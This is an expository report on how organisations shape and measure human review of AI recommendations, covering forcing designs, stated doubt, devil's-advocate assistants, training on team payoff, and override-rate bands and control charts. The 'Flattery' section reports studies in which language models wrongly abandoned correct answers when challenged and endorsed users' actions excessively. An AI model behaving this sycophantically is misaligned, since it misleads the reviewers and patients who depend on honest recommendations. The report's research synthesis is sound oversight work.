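Most of the legal tests in the previous section concern the reviewer. A company can also change how the advice reaches the reviewer, in three ways. It can redesign the screen so that reviewers have to think before they accept a recommendation. It can tell the assistant to argue with reviewers or state its doubts. Or it can train the model on how good reviewers' decisions are after they read its advice, and not on the advice alone. If the model is usually right, this training may teach it to discourage disagreement.

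### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. In some rounds participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In other rounds the researchers used a "cognitive forcing" design, which is meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgement. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

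When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary display and 48 percent with a forcing design. The forcing design raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent. People who had no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong picks.

Over all the meals, accuracy was 56 percent with the ordinary display and 57 percent with forcing, a difference that could easily be chance. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, so it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that participants rejected about 28 percent of correct suggestions with the ordinary display and about 33 percent with forcing. A manager who tracked overrides would have seen the rate rise from about 30 to 38 percent and might have concluded that people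 were checking better, although they made about as many mistakes as before.

The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a common recommendation, did not work detectably better here than making them wait.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the forcing designs raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, the share rose only from 3 to 6 percent, which may be due to chance.

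Even someone who knows exactly how reliable the AI is may have good reason to accept its advice without working through the problem. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a model in which people weigh the effort of solving a problem against the gain in accuracy. Suppose a claims assessor gains $1 for a correct decision, loses $1 for a wrong one, and values the effort of working through a file at 40 cents. On her own she is right 90 percent of the time, which earns her an average of 80 cents, or 40 cents after subtracting the effort. Accepting advice that is right 75 percent of the time earns her an average of 50 cents, so she does better by deferring to the AI even though it is less accurate than she is.

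The proposed remedy is a bonus for deciding independently. A bonus of more than 10 cents would lead the assessor to do so, and her employer would gain because she is better than the AI. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, accepting its advice would earn her 90 cents, and a bonus of more than 50 cents would lead her to decide independently and make more mistakes.

### Assistants that state their doubts

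An assistant can tell users how far to trust it without any change to the interface. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three versions of this idea with ordinary advice from GPT-4o, then a leading language model. The 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the advice. The researchers chose advice that was right about half the time on the reasoning questions.

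One version added a standard reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted in red the words the model had assigned a low probability. The last gave the reasoning and left participants to work out the answer.

On the reasoning questions, the highlighting and the missing answer both made people more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Only the plain reminder improved the balance between the two errors, and it did so on the reasoning questions but not with the beans.

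None of the three versions significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, participants answered 36 percent of the reasoning questions correctly alone and 46 percent with advice. They would have reached 62 percent if they had always chosen the right answer when either their own or the advised one was correct. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since in some conditions it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they judged it well.

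Other evidence on highlighting points the opposite way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, but no better at spotting its errors. Readers may assume that the system has checked the unmarked words. In the same experiment, people who saw uncertainty marked on relationships between facts clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking for themselves.

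Stated doubt can help only if the assistant expresses more of it when it is wrong. The reminder that Bo and colleagues tested was the same on every answer, so it did not indicate which answers to check. It may have worked because it was new. Each participant saw it at most four times, and the researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore it, as doctors learn to ignore drug alerts. They suggest showing a warning only when the chance of error is particularly high.

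### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a decision whether or not they think it is wrong. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives the instructions for an assistant that plays this role when a group chooses between job applicants. The assistant must identify the applicant the group favours, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It may not invent facts or suggest which qualities matter most.

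In a group, such an assistant may help people who already disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes discussions in which junior members faced pressure to go along with the rest. One said afterwards of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members described the AI's effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought that if the outcome would be the same, the group might as well save its energy.

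Microsoft researchers tested a similar approach with people working alone. *It makes you think* (2025) describes a study in which 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI that suggested criteria. The system could add "provocations", which were short critiques of its own suggestions, with alternatives. Participants reported thinking more critically, but the study was small and the gains it found were qualitative. It does not establish whether the shortlists were better or whether people rejected more bad suggestions than good ones.

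That gap is serious because an adviser who objects to everything doesn't show which decisions need changing. Suppose a committee makes 100 decisions between two options and gets 10 wrong, and the assistant challenges all 100. If the committee reverses half of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the right ones, it corrects 5 mistakes and makes 9 new ones.

Now suppose the assistant objects only to the 20 decisions it rates as doubtful, and these include 6 of the 10 mistakes. If the committee reacts to each objection as before, it corrects 3 mistakes and introduces one or two new ones. That is fewer corrections than when the assistant objected to all 100 decisions, but they outnumber the new mistakes, and the members have only 20 objections to read. The second-look alert in German breast screening worked like this, appearing only when a radiologist had cleared a scan that the AI rated highly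 suspicious.

### Rewarding the decision instead of the advice

Developers usually train a recommender to be right as often as possible, as if nobody stood between its output and the decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed training it for the result the team achieves. They start with a model of the user:

1. The user sees a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, then either accepts it or solves the case herself.
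2. A correct decision is worth 1, and a wrong one costs β.
3. Solving the case costs λ in effort, and she is right with probability a.
4. She accepts when the AI's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β), because above that level accepting pays at least as well as doing the work.

Training then rewards the AI according to the payoff from her choice. If her own work is always right, a mistake subtracts 1 from the payoff and her effort subtracts 0.5, she accepts any recommendation with a confidence of 75 percent or more. Below that, she does the work herself and the payoff is 0.5, whatever the AI recommended. Making the AI more accurate in those cases doesn't raise the team's payoff unless it becomes accurate enough for her to accept its recommendation.

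A less accurate adviser can then be the better one. For example, two advisers each see 100 cases with two possible answers. The first is certain and right in 40 cases, and about 73 percent confident in the other 60, of which it gets 44 right. The second is certain and right in 60 cases and guesses in the other 40, getting 20 right. The first adviser is 84 percent accurate and the second 80 percent. The user accepts the certain answers, which are worth 1 each, and solves the remaining cases herself, which are worth 0.5 each after her effort. Her total payoff is 40 + 30 = 70 with the first adviser and 60 + 20 = 80 with the second. She makes no mistakes with either adviser, and she overrides 16 of the first one's recommendations and 20 of the second's.

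Bansal and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit (two datasets), reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected payoff, calculated from the model's confidence, usually rose. The actual payoff, calculated from whether the model's answers were right, fell on all four real datasets with both types of model they tried. For hospital deaths, a simple model's expected payoff rose from 0.69 to 0.76, while its actual payoff fell from 0.80 to about 0.77.

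The results for reoffending and one of the credit datasets are worse than they look, because the team's payoff after the new training was 0.5, exactly what the user earns by solving every case alone. The model's confidence had apparently fallen so low that the simulated user never accepted its advice. An assistant that learns to express doubt about everything invites a lot of disagreement but doesn't help the user.

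### A hiring game in which the less accurate adviser won

In the experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people each decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would get 76 percent of the decisions right.

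The "predictive" algorithm gave the advice most likely to be right. Three of the five applicants with personality type E were good, so it recommended hiring all five. The "complementary" algorithm recommended rejecting all five, because two of the three good ones were engineers, whom participants could be expected to hire whatever the algorithm recommended, and two of the remaining three applicants were bad. The algorithms agreed about every other applicant.

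| | Predictive | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if people follow all the advice | 76% | 72% |
| Correct if people hire every engineer and otherwise follow the advice | 84% | 88% |
| Correct decisions by participants | 76.2% | 81.6% |
| Recommendations that participants overrode | 19.7% | 25.6% |

Participants without advice got 69.5 percent right. With the predictive algorithm, they did about as well as the algorithm alone. With the complementary algorithm, they did better than either they or the algorithm did alone, and they overrode more of its recommendations. An organisation that set an upper limit of 20 percent on overrides would have investigated the team using the complementary algorithm and approved of the other, even though the other performed worse.

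Participants still overrode more often than they should have. Someone who hired every engineer and otherwise followed the complementary algorithm would override 4 of the 25 recommendations, or 16 percent. The extra overrides were mostly noise and kept the team well below the 88 percent it could have reached.

The game did not test one risk of this design. The complementary algorithm gives advice that its designers know to be wrong for some engineers, and the design works only if people reject that advice. Staff who are tired or afraid to disagree may follow it, and the organisation then gets 72 percent instead of 76. The participants had also read how their algorithm worked and could see a chart of the whole applicant pool, whereas few recruiters could say so precisely what information they have that the software lacks.

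McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also suggest a method for ordinary data. The designer finds the types of case in which people deciding without help were often wrong, and has the algorithm recommend the opposite course in those cases and make no recommendation in others. This does not make decisions worse on average under their assumptions, one of which is that people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. The method also requires data on how rejected applicants would have done, so selective labels are a problem here too.

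### Training language models on readers' decisions

People are affected by how a language model words its answer as well as by the answer itself. *LACIE* (2024) describes an early attempt to account for this in training by using a simulated listener, a second model that reads each response and accepts or rejects its answer. The training treats accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good outcomes. Rejecting a correct answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. The researchers hid the answer itself from the listener, so that it had to judge by how confident the rest of the response sounded.

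Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used real people's decisions. Their main task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. A language model supplied hints about what to look for but gave no verdict. The training had three steps:

1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, each of whom saw posts with hints.
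2. They trained a small model to predict, from a post and its hints, what share of readers would answer "AI".
3. They had a language model write eight sets of hints for each new post. The small model estimated how many readers would answer correctly after each set, and the training reinforced the sets that scored best.

In a randomised test with 1,277 people, those who saw no hints were right 50.2 percent of the time, about chance. Those who saw hints from the trained model were right 63.8 percent of the time. The best alternative, which used an AI's simulated decisions in place of people's, reached 55.2 percent. The trained model's hints raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent on posts written by people and from 45 to 61 percent on posts written by AI. A second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, gave similar results.

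Shu and colleagues rewarded the logarithm of the predicted share of correct readers, which gives the model a reason to leave some readers disagreeing. Suppose the model assigns a 70 percent probability to a post being written by an AI, and its hints can produce any split among readers. If the reward were simply the share of correct readers, its best policy would be to persuade everyone to answer "AI". With the logarithm, persuading 99 percent of them has an expected reward of about −1.39, because the penalty is severe in the 30 percent of cases where the model is wrong. Persuading 70 percent has an expected reward of about −0.61, the highest possible. Under the best hints, the share of readers who disagree therefore equals the probability the model assigns to being wrong, which is 30 percent here.

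This is a more precise aim than inviting disagreement in general, but it can reduce accuracy. If readers who disagree do so at random, only 58 percent of readers will be right on average, against 70 percent if they all follow the model. Leaving room for dissent helps when the dissenters know something relevant. It may also protect against a model whose estimate of its own accuracy is wrong.

Readers still did worse than an AI could have done alone. When the researchers had a language model take the role of a participant, with the original hints, it was right 76.4 percent of the time. An organisation that only wanted to identify AI-written posts would do better to rely on the software alone.

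Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a model to supply what an existing recommendation leaves out. They rewarded it according to their estimate of how much the facts it picked out would improve the accuracy of the best possible decision, compared with using the recommendation alone. The model earned nothing for facts that were not in the text, and it earned the full reward for returning no facts when it had nothing to add.

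In one experiment, 232 people saw a recommendation based on one demographic group's views and tried to predict whether most people in a wider group would judge a chatbot conversation toxic. They were right 49.8 percent of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9 percent with added facts. When they saw a second model's direct prediction instead of the facts, they were right only 48.2 percent of the time, although that prediction contained at least as much useful information. For a nurse or loan officer, an assistant that points out a relevant fact may therefore be more useful than one that gives another verdict or asks whether they are sure.

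All these methods need cases with known answers. A model that predicts people's reactions also goes out of date as they get used to the assistant, and it may be inaccurate from the start. Shu and colleagues' small model was right 64 percent of the time when predicting which of two sets of hints would help readers more.

### Flattery and the developers' rules

An assistant can fail by giving in as well as by insisting. Suppose an assistant recommends that a patient wait, a nurse objects that the patient is urgent, and the assistant immediately agrees. She may be right, but she has learned nothing from its agreement if it would have agreed with any objection. The hospital's records may also show no override, because her decision matches the assistant's final recommendation. To count overrides, the hospital has to save the assistant's original recommendation.

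Early AI assistants gave in very easily when users questioned their answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they were sure of their answers, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. That model is long obsolete, but later models still flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more.

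This is a problem for any developer who trains on users' ratings. Shu and colleagues found that the hints people preferred did not help them decide. They collected 18,891 judgements about which of two sets of hints people preferred and trained a model to write the preferred kind. Readers given the model's hints were no more than 55.2 percent accurate, and on posts written by AI they did no better than readers given no hints.

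Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have written rules against flattery. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model should not flatter people, should express no more or less confidence than it has, and should encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell assistants not to change their position merely to agree with the user, and to mention uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. The rule on uncertainty is close to the selective warning that Bo and colleagues recommend.

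A model could obey all of these rules without ever asking a user to check its advice. The rules also describe what the developers want, which is not evidence of how the models behave. An organisation can test its own assistant by having staff object to some recommendations known to be right and others known to be wrong. A good assistant gives way much more often when its recommendation is wrong, rather than giving way equally often in both cases out of politeness.

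### The case for inviting disagreement

The main concern is that assistants have become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not study staff reviewing recommendations, but a junior doctor with a correct objection may find it hard to defend against a system this persuasive, particularly if she noticed something about the patient that she can't easily put into words.

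If that happens often, people will override fewer wrong recommendations. If the assistant first asked the doctor what she had noticed, and only then defended its own view, her objection would have a better chance. Her answer might also include a fact that changes the assistant's recommendation.

### The case against

When the AI is much better than the person, extra disagreement mostly adds errors. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams lost performance when making decisions and gained when creating content. They usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and better than either alone where the person was stronger. The most recent experiments,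 from 2022 and 2023, showed no clear loss or gain.

Newer evidence suggests that better AI has not closed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

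These averages do not mean that people should never override the AI. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people who ordered stock with a language model's help did about 10 percent better than whichever did better alone, people or the model. The combination also did best in McLaughlin and Spiess's game, because participants had information that the algorithm lacked. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though such studies may have differed in other ways. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where the AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

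The meal experiment suggests roughly how often an AI must be wrong before prompting people to think harder on every case is worthwhile. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, the gains would exceed the losses only if the AI was wrong in more than about 21 percent of cases (5 / (19 + 5)). With an AI that was wrong 5 percent of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is an estimate from rounded averages, and experts might lose less. But many organisations use recommenders with error rates well below 21 percent, and for them a prompt on every case could easily do harm.

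If the invitation to disagree appears with every recommendation, it may also cause alert fatigue. Inattentive recruiters working with a good AI could ignore it as easily as doctors ignore drug warnings.

The evidence favours training assistants to report doubt when they have it, to ask for facts that are not in the file, and to keep to a correct recommendation when someone objects without giving a reason. An organisation can test whether assistants should also invite disagreement on particular kinds of case. It could show the invitation on a random half of those cases, then have reviewers judge a sample from each half without seeing the recommendation or the decision. The invitation is worth keeping if it leads people to override more wrong recommendations and hardly any more right ones. If overrides of both rise together, it has only made people more likely to disagree, whether or not the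 recommendation is right.

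## How to calculate the upper and lower limits

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes that researchers have not agreed on a single rate at which people should accept an AI's advice. An organisation can still work out rough limits if it knows how often the recommender is wrong, how serious each kind of mistake is, and what share of the recommender's errors it expects staff to catch.

### Deriving the band

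Take a decision with two possible answers. Let Cm be the cost of an error that staff leave standing, and Cw the cost of a wrong override, which turns a correct recommendation into an error. If a share q of overrides are correct, the average override saves q·Cm and costs (1 − q)·Cw. These are equal when q reaches

q* = Cw / (Cw + Cm)

so overrides pay on average only if their precision is above q*. When both mistakes cost the same, q* is 50 percent.

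Staff cannot correct more errors than the recommender makes. If it is wrong in 10 percent of 1,000 cases, at most 100 overrides can be correct. A team that makes 250 overrides therefore has a precision of at most 40 percent. This is below the break-even precision (q*) of 50 percent, so its overrides do more harm than good. In general, precision cannot exceed the error rate divided by the override rate (e/r), so any override rate above e/q* is harmful. In this example, the upper limit is 20 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when all errors are equally harmful and the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate, the final decisions are always less accurate than the AI's own.

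The 20 percent limit is generous, because a team that overrides 20 percent of recommendations would have to catch every error just to break even. If tests show that staff catch at most 60 percent of errors, correct overrides cannot exceed 6 percent of recommendations, and the upper limit falls to 12 percent.

The lower limit depends on m, the minimum share of errors that the organisation expects staff to catch. If the recommender's error rate is e, staff have to override at least e·m of all recommendations. With e at 10 percent and m at 50 percent, the lower limit is 5 percent, and the band is 5 to 20 percent.

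| Error rate | Costs | Break-even precision, q* | Lower limit (m = 50%) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | Missed error costs four times as much | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | Wrong override costs four times as much | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 1% | Equal | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | Missed error costs four times as much | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |

When a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrong override, one good override makes up for four bad ones, so the upper limit rises to 50 percent. The lower limit stays the same unless the organisation also raises m, which it probably should. The prison standard of 5 to 15 percent would follow from an error rate of 10 percent, an m of 50 percent and a wrong override that does twice as much harm as a missed error. However, the standard does not include this reasoning, and a form with a different error rate would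 need a different range.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets a minimal lower limit of more than zero overrides, because an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing it. But when errors are rare enough, the organisation may not want a review at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test where one AI model checked drafts by another. Under the test's instructions, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error (27/600). With a single lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors, so by the same calculation a quick check would be worth doing above an error rate of about 1.6 percent. At 1 percent, neither check would be worth the time, and a lower limit of 0.5 percent would only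 make staff do work that takes more time than it saves.

### Estimating the error rate

The limits are only as accurate as the estimate of e. Suppose reviewers re-examine 200 randomly chosen files and find that the recommendation was wrong in 20. The best estimate of e is 10 percent, but the true figure could easily be between 7 and 15 percent. With equal costs, the upper limit could then be as low as 14 percent or as high as 30. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and asking staff to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Documenting both also means that agreeing no longer takes less paperwork than disagreeing.

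Uncertainty about the error rate is much greater when an organisation learns the outcomes of only some recommendations, a problem known as selective labels. If a bank learns the outcomes of 70 percent of its AI's recommendations and finds that 8 percent of those were wrong, the AI's overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.6 percent (if all the others were right) to 35.6 percent (if all the others were wrong).

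The method also works badly when luck decides the outcome. In the earlier lending example, 92 of every 100 low scorers would have repaid, so the model's advice to refuse them was wrong in hindsight 92 percent of the time. The break-even precision for approving them was 95 percent, so the formula gives an upper limit of 97 percent, which is effectively no limit. Yet an officer who approved low scorers at random would lose money at any override rate. The calculation is more useful when a careful reviewer could have identified the right answer at the time.

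Even a good estimate of the AI's error rate goes out of date. If an update halves the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, the band drops to between 2.5 and 10 percent, and a team that keeps overriding 12 percent of recommendations is now certain to do harm. In the heart-sound experiment, the error rate instead rose from 10 to 100 percent within one session.

### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones?

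A disagreement rate between the limits doesn't show that people are checking the AI well, since Team A and Team B in the first section had the same rate and opposite results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines reliance as how often people go with the AI when their own first judgement differed from the AI's. It then compares their results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

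Suppose a claims assessor disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right about 40 of the 50 routine claims and 20 of the 50 unusual ones. An ideal assessor would follow the AI on the routine claims and her own judgement on the unusual ones, and get 70 right. The real assessor follows the AI on 60 percent of each group and gets 52 right. If she had still followed it 60 times, but on all the routine claims and only 10 unusual ones, she would have got 68 right, the most possible at that rate.

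She therefore made 18 fewer correct decisions than the ideal assessor. She lost 2 by following the AI too often, called reliance loss in the framework, and 16 by following it in the wrong cases, called discrimination loss. A rule about how often she may disagree could recover only the 2 decisions lost by following the AI too often.

Something similar happened in a real experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The framework's developers reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

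Two simpler rates use the same data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines relative AI reliance as how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also uses, is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The claims assessor scores 60 percent on the first and 40 percent on the second. When the two rates add up to 100 percent, as here, the person is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong.

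Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure, Q, that does not require first judgements. It runs from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at a given override rate, to 1, for the best. Team A scores 0.6 and Team B about 0.1. A team can score well on Q and still override too often. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and a team overrides half of its recommendations, including all the wrong ones, the team scores 1 even though only 60 percent of its decisions are correct. An organisation that uses Q therefore has to report the override rate beside it.

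All of these measures require known right answers, so most workplaces could calculate them only from planted cases or a carefully reviewed sample.

### Chance and control charts

A reviewer who overrides 10 percent of recommendations in the long run will usually override between 4 and 16 in a batch of 100. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, and the count usually falls within two standard deviations of the expected 10. With 400 cases the usual range narrows to between 7 and 13 percent, and with 25 it widens to between 0 and about 20 percent.

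Suppose she handles 100 cases a month, and her manager compares her monthly override rate with the prison standard of 5 to 15 percent. Even if she never changes how she works, she has about a 6 percent chance of falling outside that range in any one month and a 55 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. The problem is worse when the recommender is rarely wrong. If it errs in 1 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer will record no overrides in about 37 percent of 100-case batches.

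Factories use control charts to tell chance variation from a real change, and managers can do the same with overrides. They plot each month's override rate around the long-run average, p, and draw the upper and lower limits at p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases that month. For a team with an average of 10 percent and 400 cases a month, the limits are 5.5 and 14.5 percent. A rate outside the limits is very unlikely to be due to chance. Eight months in a row on the same side of the average would also be suspicious, since the chance of that in any given eight months is only 1 in 128 if nothing has changed.

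An organisation needs both a control chart, which detects change, and a band, which marks the range it considers acceptable. If the band is 5 to 20 percent, a team that always overrides 30 percent of recommendations is outside it but will never trigger the chart. A team whose rate falls from 18 to 7 percent stays within the band, but with 400 cases a month its new rate is far below the chart's lower line of about 12 percent. A chart would also have flagged the fall in radiologists' rejections of positive lung scans from 30 to 12 percent, although someone would still have had to find out why it happened.

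The formula assumes that cases are independent. Overrides often come in clusters, for example when police arrest several armed teenagers in one week, so limits based on the actual variation between past months are safer.

### Separate bands for different cases

The harm done by each of the two mistakes usually depends on the direction of the override. The hospital considered one case of under-triage as bad as ten of over-triage. Suppose its recommender labels 800 patients "not urgent", wrongly for 5 percent of them, and 200 "urgent", wrongly for 30 percent. The upper limit is then 55 percent of the "not urgent" labels for raising a patient's urgency and 33 percent of the "urgent" labels for lowering it. Nurses who made no mistakes would raise 40 patients and lower 60, so a rule that half of overrides should go each way would be wrong.

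Error rates also differ between types of case. If a recommender is wrong about 5 percent of routine claims and 30 percent of complex ones, the equal-cost band is 2.5 to 10 percent for routine claims and 15 to 60 percent for complex ones. If a fifth of claims are complex, the overall error rate is 10 percent and the overall band is 5 to 20 percent. Under the overall band, a specialist in complex claims who overrides 25 percent of recommendations would be investigated, though she might be doing well. A colleague who overrides 12 percent of recommendations on routine claims would not be, though his overrides must be doing harm.

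Splitting the figures by direction, case type and reviewer soon leaves too few cases in each group. A manager can avoid some of this splitting by giving each reviewer one band based on their mix of work. If 80 percent of a reviewer's claims are complex and 20 percent are routine, the expected error rate is 25 percent and the band is 12.5 to 50 percent.

A year-long trial in the United States shows how much case type can matter. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose software chose products to remove from the shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). If wrongly rejecting a recommendation cost as much as wrongly accepting one, rejecting that many could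 raise profit only if the software was wrong at least a quarter of the time. The retailer acted on the buyers' rejections in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the rest.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. New products have no sales history for the software to use, while buyers hear from manufacturers about early demand. Overrides lost money on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. A tight cap on overrides for older products and a loose one for new products would have kept most of the benefit, whereas one cap for all products would have blocked some of the buyers' best decisions.

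*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) ranks individual overrides by their expected quality. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can make them larger. Managers overrode about 7 percent of daily prices. For each override, the study used Zalando's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price.

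In the first trial, they blocked a random selection from the half of overrides with the worst forecasts. Profit on those products rose substantially, although revenue fell by 60 percent. In the second trial, which covered about 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of forecast and found no significant effect on profit. Blocking overrides in the half with better forecasts reduced profit. Blocking those in the other half seemed to increase it, but that result could have been chance.

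So a company may do better to block overrides it expects to fail than to limit their number. But each trial lasted about two weeks, and managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, so the results may leave out the later cost of unsold clothes. The filter also relies on the company's forecasts, so it may block a manager who has noticed a trend missing from the forecasts. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

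### Limiting how far people can depart from a forecast

When a recommendation is a number, an organisation can limit how far people can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict real school students' percentile ranks in a maths test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. A statistical model was available, and participants knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

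In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32 percent chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76 percent among people who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People therefore accepted a limit on the size of changes about as readily as a limit on their number.

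The second experiment varied the cap. Of people who could not change the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent of those who could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. A change of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much.

In the third experiment, participants made one round of forecasts and then chose a method for the next. Those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by no more than 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Participants who used the model's forecasts unchanged had an average error of 18.2, which was not significantly different from the 17.9 with capped changes. Since participants chose their own method, these groups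 may have differed in skill. But the researchers had randomly offered some participants capped changes and others free ones, and those offered capped changes did better overall. In the first round, participants were also no less satisfied with a capped method than with a free one.

A cap may help less in a workplace than it did in the experiments. Much of the improvement in the first two experiments came from people who would otherwise have refused to use the model, and staff often can't refuse. The participants also had exactly the same information as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. For example, a 10 percent cap on changes to a sales forecast would be a poor rule for a manager who has just learned that the biggest customer has gone bankrupt.

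### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An organisation can also have people review only the cases in which the model is unsure. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets two thresholds on the model's estimated probability that the answer is yes. The model decides the cases above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and people decide those in between. To get the most decisions right, people should take the cases closest to 50 percent, where the model is most likely to be wrong. If missing a "yes" is four times as bad as a false alarm, they should take those closest to 20 percent.

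Muric and Minton applied the method to their company's software for matching records. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the software finds most true matches and makes few false ones. They estimated that people would need to review fewer than 3 percent of the pairs of records to bring F1 above 0.985, and that reviewing more would add little. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the software's probabilities are accurate and that reviewers never make a mistake. Muric and Minton had no correct answers to check the estimates against.

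Sending people only the cases where the model has low confidence raises the override band. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, with 16 errors in the 800 high-confidence cases and 84 in the 200 low-confidence cases. If people see only those 200, the error rate among their cases is 42 percent, and the equal-cost band rises from 5 to 20 percent to 21 to 84 percent. A manager who kept the old band would investigate every competent reviewer for overriding too often.

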